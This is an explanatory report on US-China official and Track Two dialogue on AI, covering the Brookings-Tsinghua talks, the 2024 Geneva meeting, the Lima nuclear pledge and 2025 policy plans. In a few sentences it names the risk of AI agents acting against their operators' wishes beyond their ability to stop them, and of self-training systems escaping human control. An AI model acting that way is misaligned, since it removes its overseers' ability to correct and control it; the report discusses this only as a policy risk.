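# Official and Track Two AI dialogue between the United States and China since 2025

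## Official and unofficial dialogue, and what the two countries have to discuss

The United States and China held their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. The talks then lapsed, and the two governments did not agree to resume them until May 2026. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a standing dialogue and agreed on a channel for either government to tell the other about a serious event involving AI. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because the Trump administration has since that month used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, not only for systems that surpass humans. Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Before and alongside these official meetings, professors, retired diplomats and generals, and people from industry have discussed the same subject in private.

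### The three tracks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track One means talks between officials who speak for their governments, including summits, negotiating rounds and calls between ministers. Track Two means private talks between experts and former officials who cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 brings together serving officials and people from outside government. According to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, the officials attend in a personal capacity, so they can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas that are not yet policy.

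A Track 1.5 meeting can include more officials from one country than from the other. On August 25, 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with about 40 people and AI on the agenda. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, listed officials from Chinese government departments and local governments, but described the Americans as figures from strategic and business circles. At such a meeting, Americans may be talking to Chinese officials with no one present to speak for the US government.

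### How a Track Two works

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s. Peter Jones, a scholar of the practice at the University of Ottawa, thinks the term may have been a mistake, because diplomacy is the work of people who represent a state, and these participants do not. His *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) describes most of the meetings as small, informal and part of a process that runs over many sessions, often with an impartial third party as moderator. Participants are supposed to step back from their governments' positions and examine the underlying causes of the dispute.

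Think tanks, universities and non-profits convene the unofficial dialogues. Foundations usually pay for them, and sometimes governments do, so Jones insists that convenors refuse money with conditions attached and disclose who funds them. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that helped with the table tennis exchanges between the two countries in the early 1970s, runs several dialogues. Its dialogue on the digital economy, co-hosted with the China-U.S. Green Fund, met in Beijing from October 28 to 31, 2025. According to the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record about semiconductors, AI and mobile networks, then drew up joint recommendations.

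Confidentiality protects the participants. A retired official who suggests a concession does not want it reported in the press, and a Chinese academic has at least as much reason to be careful. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, says people speak more candidly when they do not have to produce a public consensus. She is cited in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report on the unofficial talks.

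Track Two dialogue affects policy only if its ideas reach officials. Participants brief officials in confidence, write memos, or publish articles under their own names, and some later take government jobs themselves. Convenors like to invite retired senior officials because their former colleagues in government will still talk to them. Governments also use Track Two meetings to explore options before negotiating. After China cut off military talks in 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the Biden White House used Track Two meetings to explore at what level and on which topics the talks might resume. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that her side took the answers back into formal channels and negotiated there. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

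Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, makes a larger claim in the same KPBS report. He says years of quiet Track Two work made possible the November 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan took part in such dialogues, so he is not a neutral judge of their effect. Beran's account is narrower but is stronger evidence, because she was on the government's side of the exchange when it happened.

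Governments tolerate unofficial dialogue partly because they can disown it. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings-Tsinghua group, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have "total deniability" over what comes out of it. They can adopt ideas that are well received and disown the others, which nobody in office proposed. Edelman adds that people in government don't have time to sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write fifty-page studies of each question.

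George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, complained about deniability because he feared that private visitors would confuse foreign governments about Washington's position. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with an initiative. Practitioners also describe an "autonomy dilemma", in which people close to power can get an idea to the right officials but tend to think as those officials do, while independent people think more freely but officials don't listen to them.

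Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that experts discussing AI may also pass on technical knowledge that strengthens a rival's systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Sharing safety methods can carry this risk too, because some make a model easier to steer and therefore more useful, including for attack. Guest and Williams suggest keeping to subjects that participants can discuss without revealing trade secrets, such as risk assessment before release, national regulation and shared "red lines".

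Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that also runs unofficial dialogues, told NPR that these dialogues can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. They need some support from both governments. In September 2026 some participants found the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors.

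### Why these two countries

American and Chinese companies make most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Many Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

The United States has a short lead over China in AI models. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it trailed the best publicly available closed models, which are American, by about three months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months for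 open-weight models. Raschka's comparison leaves out models American companies have built but not released, so the real lead is probably longer.

Any conversation about that lead involves disputes over export controls and distillation. US export controls restrict China's ability to buy or otherwise access advanced chips and chip-making tools. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. US agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models without permission, and Beijing calls the charge groundless, as The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported.

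The US lead in AI also affects how willing each side is to talk. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports a May 2026 interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could hold talks "because we are in the lead". China has preferred to race for nuclear parity rather than negotiate limits from behind. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel suggests that it may treat AI the same way and suspect that a safety deal is a covert attempt to hold it back. If Kimmel is right, the lead that makes Bessent comfortable with talks gives Beijing a reason to offer little. However, Shanahan has noticed a change among his Chinese counterparts, who now concede that they are behind in some areas and say the subject is too important to leave alone.

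Not everyone accepts that two countries should settle such questions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that poorer countries must have a place in that governance, which cannot become a closed club of technological powers.

### The risks both sides name

AI-aided hacking was the most pressing item in 2026. In the spring the American company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, and both governments took note. Biological weapons raise a similar worry, because a capable model might give a small group knowledge that once took a trained team. Both dangers grow when the user is a terrorist or criminal organisation, which threats of retaliation may not deter. For this reason, officials and experts keep returning to "non-state actors",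 and Bessent said in May that the talks should keep powerful models away from them.

Loss of control does not require a malicious user. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could act against its operators' wishes, and they might be unable to stop it. Any of these problems can lead to military escalation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Her warning appears with those of other Chinese specialists in aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

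Bessent listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as threats, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese experts' list includes the same threats and adds fraud, deepfakes and jobs. According to NPR, it also reflects two official concerns that Washington does not share, the stability of the regime and the ability to make advanced hardware without foreign help. Chinese writers also attach conditions to dialogue. Cai would accept an exchange of incident reports and testing methods, but not Chinese submission to rules that the United States alone has written. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would keep chips in separate meetings to protect the atmosphere of the talks, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

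Shared vocabulary can hide these differences. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", an American engineer might have thought he meant preventing systems from escaping their operators' control. Kimmel points out that in Chinese usage such words can also mean protecting domestic technology and national security from foreigners, so the two governments could sign a statement on "controllable AI" and mean different things by it.

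### Who speaks for each government

At the 2024 Geneva talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the U.S. delegation. China sent the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, supported by technology and planning agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter analysis, infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, while Washington treated them as specialist work on security risks.

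In 2026 the lead passed to Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. Neither has a technical portfolio, and they seem to have been chosen more for their existing working relationship than for any connection to AI. He Lifeng had met Bessent's predecessor, Janet Yellen, several times. He first spoke to Bessent by video in February 2025, and the two stayed in contact through tariff fights and truces. A senior US official told Axios that a role for Bessent in the AI talks made sense because he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer are the administration's leading figures on China, according to TRT Haber's *ABD, Çin ile yapay zekanın "ortak risklerini" görüşmeye açık olduğunu açıkladı*.

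Beijing took longer to decide who would represent it. In July it was still working out which ministries to send, according to Quartz (2026), and it wanted technical engagement, not political talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by September the Commerce Ministry was describing the New York session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Using this mechanism gives AI a regular place in talks between two officials whom their presidents trust. It also ties AI to tariffs and rare earths, so a dispute over either could end the AI dialogue. The Foreign Ministry still speaks for China on AI governance more broadly, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun answers most public questions on the subject.

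### How to read a readout

A readout is one government's published account of a meeting. Unlike a joint statement, it does not require the other side to agree on the wording. Each government chooses what to include, and tends to report its own remarks and leave out the other side's.

After the first call between Bessent and He, each side publicized its own complaints. The US Treasury wrote that Bessent had raised fentanyl, economic imbalances and unfair policies. Chinese state media wrote that He had raised tariffs and trade restrictions, according to RNBO's *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He trade economic complaints in call* (2025). Both accounts may well be accurate, but a reader of just one would think that only one side had complained. The Geneva readouts differed in the same way. Washington stressed the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing stressed its objection to American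 restrictions.

The points that both governments report are the safest guide to what they agreed. After the September 2026 summit, both reported a dialogue, a further exchange and an incident channel, but their accounts differ in wording. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue and that the next exchange would come "by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

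The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. When asked about the term, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* noted that this reply neither confirmed nor denied what Trump had said.

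## The record before 2025

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI in private in about 2018, roughly six years before their governments held an official meeting on it. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, several of these unofficial dialogues were running, while the two governments had held one unsuccessful meeting and produced one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

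The Track Two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) grew out of a session on AI governance that Tsinghua hosted at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian gave this account at a January 2025 webinar with members of both teams, which Brookings transcribed in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). According to the South China Morning Post, Fu led the dialogue with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later headed the American team.

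Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared an arms race. Each country could see the other spending on military AI but had no way to ask what the spending was for, so it might arm itself against plans that did not exist. He and his colleagues chose a two-country format because they believed nuclear norms had started between two rivals and later spread to other states.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy and the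 dinners around the meetings did much to build trust between people whose governments trusted each other very little.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service, which gives them a reason to cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. The memos showed each team that the other knew the dangers, which weakened the argument for rushing, at least among those who read them.

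Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue. She started with short hypothetical cases and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one type of game, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players must keep the war from escalating. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country's system had failed. The first batch included a case that combined AI with nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for that subject and found that it was. Sometimes the Chinese participants supplied the scenarios, and the differences between the two sets showed what each side feared most.

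The teams also found that they lacked shared definitions. One precedent was the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of work. The AI teams tried something easier, with each side writing its own definitions in a parallel list. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", in Munich in February 2024. Brookings published the American list that August as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese list as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

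None of these definitions binds a government, but many of the American ones quote Pentagon documents, so a Chinese reader can learn from them how US policy defines a term. Schneider noted at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the American side was still waiting for China to do the same. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the glossary work in 2023, valued it because it showed where and why the two sides saw risks differently.

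One such difference concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across most tasks. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, had the impression that his Chinese colleagues doubted it would arrive soon, if ever. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, told him that current methods would not lead to AGI. Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagreed among themselves on the question. The difference mattered for official talks too, because American officials went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of very advanced systems.

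### Companies, scientists and retired officers

More groups joined the dialogue as AI improved. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* relayed its report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions rather than from the largest Chinese companies building frontier models. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to DailyAI, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

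Also in October 2023, senior computer scientists from China and Western countries, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Britain for the first International Dialogues on AI Safety. They signed a joint statement calling for coordinated work on safety research and regulation.

A separate series of talks, with retired military officers and former officials, took up AI in about 2018. It met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior US official described its work for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The group started with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other about these weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

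The former official thought that the Chinese participants preferred broad principles, and the Americans used role-play to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" kills the other country's pilot because its algorithm malfunctioned. The players soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. A government could make that claim credible only if it had tested the weapon properly and could explain the failure afterwards. So the group began drafting standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Under these standards, a country would keep a faulty weapon out of service until it had found and fixed the cause. The American participants hoped to finish the standards in Thailand. They had met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

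The meetings were not always friendly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 percent and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former US official thought this might have been a joke.

### From the military cutoff to Woodside

The official record starts with a breakdown in military contacts in August 2022, which ended talks between the two countries' theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. After the Track Two soundings that Beran described, Biden and Xi restored the military talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Chinese documents call this the San Francisco meeting. A year later, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) confirmed that all three kinds of contact had resumed.

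At Woodside the presidents also agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The anonymous participant in the Thailand series believes that without Track Two, AI would probably not have been among the summit's results. According to the participant, the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. An article in China-US Focus also described the unofficial dialogues as an important foundation for the official dialogue.

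### Why Geneva went badly

The government experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and the diplomat Yang Tao led the Chinese. Four days earlier, US officials had told reporters they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and did not expect particular results. They also ruled out joint research and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as quoted in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss those policies, above all the export controls on chips.

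According to four people who attended, the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) includes their account and an interview in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

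Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the talks failed because the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), it also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, which do know the technology. But diplomats who manage relations with the United States led it. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts*, by a Chinese analyst, points out that Beijing could have sent the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI governance, but did not.

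The same analyst had joined several expert discussions in the months before Geneva and noticed the same mismatch. The Americans kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks from advanced models seriously. Most of the Chinese experts wanted to talk about China's right to develop AI and how far US sanctions would go. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because Chinese companies were legally required to label AI content, check their training data and evaluate safety, while American companies had made voluntary promises. These experts felt that American officials had little standing to instruct China on safety. The White House also accused China of misusing AI but did not explain the charge. The analyst thought it probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and was aimed at an American audience in an election year.

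Some American criticism of Geneva is directed at Washington rather than Beijing. In a July 2026 podcast with Edelman, transcribed by Brookings, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He blamed the Biden administration for meeting before the two sides had agreed on an agenda. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who blamed Washington's fixation on competing with China.

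These accounts disagree about who was at fault but agree that the two delegations came to discuss different things. Better preparation would have spared the Americans a surprise, but it is very unlikely to have produced a bargain, because Washington had publicly excluded the subject on which Beijing wanted movement. The American disappointment is also slightly odd, given that US officials had told the press to expect no results. The Chinese analyst judged the meeting by a lower standard, calling Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and counting it a success that the two countries had talked calmly at all. He expected a second round, but none took place while Biden was president. Sun Chenghao wrote in 2026 that Geneva had made AI a "standing item" between the governments, although they had not held another such session in the two years since.

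### The words of the nuclear pledge

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on November 16, 2024. In the White House's account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first Chinese account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording, except that the verb is "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The match suggests that officials had negotiated the text in advance.

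The accounts differ more on other military uses of AI. The White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The first Chinese readout omitted this, but a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included it a few hours later.

Neither government's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons mentions AI, but the link is implied because each sentence appears in a paragraph about AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua stated the link explicitly in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which said that humans should have control "instead of AI".

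In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, and that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he saw a simple principle as a place to start.

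### Did Track Two make the pledge possible?

KPBS quoted Shanahan as saying that the pledge was "only possible" through Track Two. The experts certainly reached the idea before the presidents did. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, the Brookings team wrote that both sides had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents' sentence is very close to this. The group had been discussing AI and nuclear use since Schneider's first scenarios, and it included people who could take the idea to officials, such as Kahl, who had recently been one of the most senior civilians in the Pentagon.

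American officials, however, didn't need Track Two to give them the idea. In June 2023 Sullivan publicly proposed that nuclear powers require "a human in the loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before the Woodside summit that November, experts told reporters that nuclear command could be a point of agreement and that China seemed receptive. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, expected any deal with China to be "low-hanging fruit", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). In October 2024 a US national security memorandum set the same rule for the government's own use of AI, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* links that memorandum to the pledge.

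It is unclear why China agreed. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes more than a year of official negotiation. Beijing distrusted American proposals to reduce risk. It also had to consider Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a Chinese agreement with the United States would expose a difference between the two partners. In the autumn of 2024, China had also declined to endorse a Seoul conference text that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed since then, Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making.

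China's refusal in Seoul is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's version. Chinese and American experts had agreed on the principle by April at the latest, yet China still turned down a text containing it that autumn, so something else must have changed by November. Beijing may have preferred a sentence it had negotiated directly with Washington to one drafted by a large group of countries, or it may have wanted to end the Biden years on good terms before dealing with Trump. No direct evidence supports either explanation, but both fit the timing better than the slow work of experts does.

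*China, US launch AI dialogue*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, instead credits the official Geneva meeting with producing the pledge. That is doubtful too, because Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. The year of negotiation probably ran through other channels.

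The people closest to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue claim less than Shanahan does. Kahl said at the webinar that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents later endorsed it, which describes the order of events without claiming that the dialogue led to the endorsement. Sun, who works on the project at Tsinghua, presents the pledge as an agreement between the leaders and calls Track Two a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks.

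Track Two probably helped. By the time officials negotiated, each government could have learned from its own experts that the other side's experts accepted the principle and that the subject was safe to raise. But "only possible" goes beyond the evidence. Showing that the dialogue changed a decision would require an account like Beran's from the officials who negotiated the nuclear sentence, especially the Chinese ones.

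### What the pledge does not cover

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in the systems that inform that decision. An AI could recommend targets or judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, and a president's order to strike on its advice would still be a human decision. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that AI may bring benefits there. He proposes that the two sides divide the process into steps, assess the risk at each one and agree on red lines.

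The pledge also does not define "human control". The American glossary sets a demanding standard for the related term "meaningful human control" over weapons. Operators must make a conscious and informed decision, know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have training and a properly tested weapon. A leader who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning that nobody in the room can check might satisfy the Lima pledge but fail this standard.

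Neither government promised to let the other verify anything. Sun doubts that they could agree to this soon, because nuclear forces are among their most closely guarded secrets.

Only the general promise of prudence applied to conventional weapons. Sun hopes to extend the principle to other strategic weapons and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is much more sceptical. It calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. It also argues that the pledge cannot serve as a model for safety agreements that would constrain China's development of AI, because Beijing gave up so little by making it. In Shenzhen in 2026, the two governments returned to the subject of human control of military decisions.

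The pledge also depended on a president who had two months left in office. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he said, adding that the new administration would make its own decisions.

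## January to October 2025, when official AI talks stopped

The official AI dialogue had already lapsed when Trump took office, and he did not revive it in the first nine months of his term. No public account mentions a meeting between American and Chinese officials on AI risks in that time. In May 2026, aisafetychina described a "two year freeze" in direct contact on AI safety. Xiao Qian, writing for CISS that September, also dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024. At the time, in mid-2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported only that the talks "may have stalled", and neither government seems to have formally cancelled them.

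A Chinese analyst who took part in unofficial exchanges recalls in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that some people expected the new White House to revive the safety talks, but it stayed "relatively cold" towards them. When the two governments negotiated over AI, they mostly argued about China's access to computing power and chip export controls, which the Americans had refused to discuss in Geneva a year earlier. They were no longer discussing AI's risks.

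China's leaders said more in public about cooperation than America's did. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior officials in China, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. Premier Li Qiang said in July that the world urgently needed a consensus on balancing AI development against security, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Both men were appealing to all countries, and neither is reported to have asked Washington for a second round of the Geneva talks. But China opened a formal AI dialogue with Britain in mid-2025, so it did not object in principle to bilateral talks with a Western government.

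There is no record of American officials making a comparable public appeal for talks in 2025. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That position does not rule out talks between two governments, and the administration agreed to such talks in 2026.

### Paris and the American plan

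Vice President JD Vance set out the new US approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned other countries that they would lose control of their information infrastructure if they partnered with authoritarian governments on technology. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Under Biden, American officials had gone to Geneva to press China on the dangers of advanced AI. Vance's speech suggested that the new administration was much less interested in discussing those dangers with anyone.

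The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, would have handled the technical side of the talks. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept much of its testing work.

On July 23 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which does not propose talks with China. Its chapter on diplomacy presents China as a rival whose influence the United States should counter in the international bodies that write AI rules and standards. The plan recommends stricter enforcement of export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips end up, and pressure on allies to adopt matching controls. Under the plan, the renamed center is also to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

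The plan calls for the government to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons, threats similar to those Bessent wanted to discuss with China in 2026. But in 2025 the administration treated this as work for American agencies, American companies and, in places, allies. The plan could have given officials a reason to talk to Beijing about biological weapons, but it did not instruct them to do so.

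Export controls were an older source of friction. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) reports that experts from both countries who met in Beijing that October agreed that Trump had "generally continued" Biden's policies in the digital economy, including the restrictions on advanced chips. The two governments had met under Biden despite those restrictions. By 2025, however, the U.S. government no longer had a safety agenda it wanted to bring to a meeting.

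### The Shanghai plan and the proposed organization

Three days after the American plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The timing was probably a coincidence, though it made the Chinese plan look like a reply. Trump had ordered his plan in January with a 180-day deadline, and the Shanghai conference is an annual event.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) summarizes the Chinese plan's 13 proposals for international collaboration, several of which could have served as an agenda for talks with Washington. The plan asks for shared testing platforms whose results countries would recognize, so that a model judged safe in one country would not need entirely separate testing in another. It also calls for a global framework for sharing threat information, for emergency response, and for safety guidelines for open-source developers. The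 proposed exchange of threat information is similar to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on 14 months later.

China's plan puts the United Nations at the centre of AI cooperation and calls for faster work on standards at bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The American plan expresses distrust of AI proposals from bodies including the UN and the ITU. Each government's plan therefore made the other's preferred setting harder to accept. A bilateral meeting would have avoided the problem, but neither plan proposed one.

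It is also unclear how far the Chinese plan committed anyone. Concordia AI pointed out that it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and named no agency to carry it out. But the Foreign Ministry called that same month for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Beijing evidently supported the general aim, even if nobody had worked out the details.

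Li used the same conference to propose a world AI cooperation organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Its stated goals were cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and coordinated governance. At a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organizations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. Concordia AI thought the meeting was mainly about cooperation with developing countries, with safety a lesser theme. The organization was never a very promising place for Washington and Beijing to discuss frontier models. A year after Li's proposal, it had 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

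The plan's language on safety raised another doubt. That month, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) challenged what it saw as a spreading belief among Western researchers and developers that Chinese views on AI safety were converging with theirs. Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference gives the paper some support. The organisation found that Chinese regulators were still mostly concerned with whether AI output complies with state content rules, and thought they were unlikely to be receptive to proposals about loss of control.

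The speeches in Shanghai in 2025, however, suggest that experts with access to the leadership were worried about catastrophic risks. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that systems that direct their own training could develop beyond human control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a think tank under the industry ministry, warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Regulators' daily work may well still be about content, so an American delegation in 2025 would have heard quite different concerns depending on whether Beijing sent regulators or these experts.

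### China's new safety network

Chinese institutions had meanwhile created a possible partner for foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They launched it in February at the Paris summit, where Vance distanced himself from the word "safety". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. Its Chinese name puts development first and translates roughly as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.

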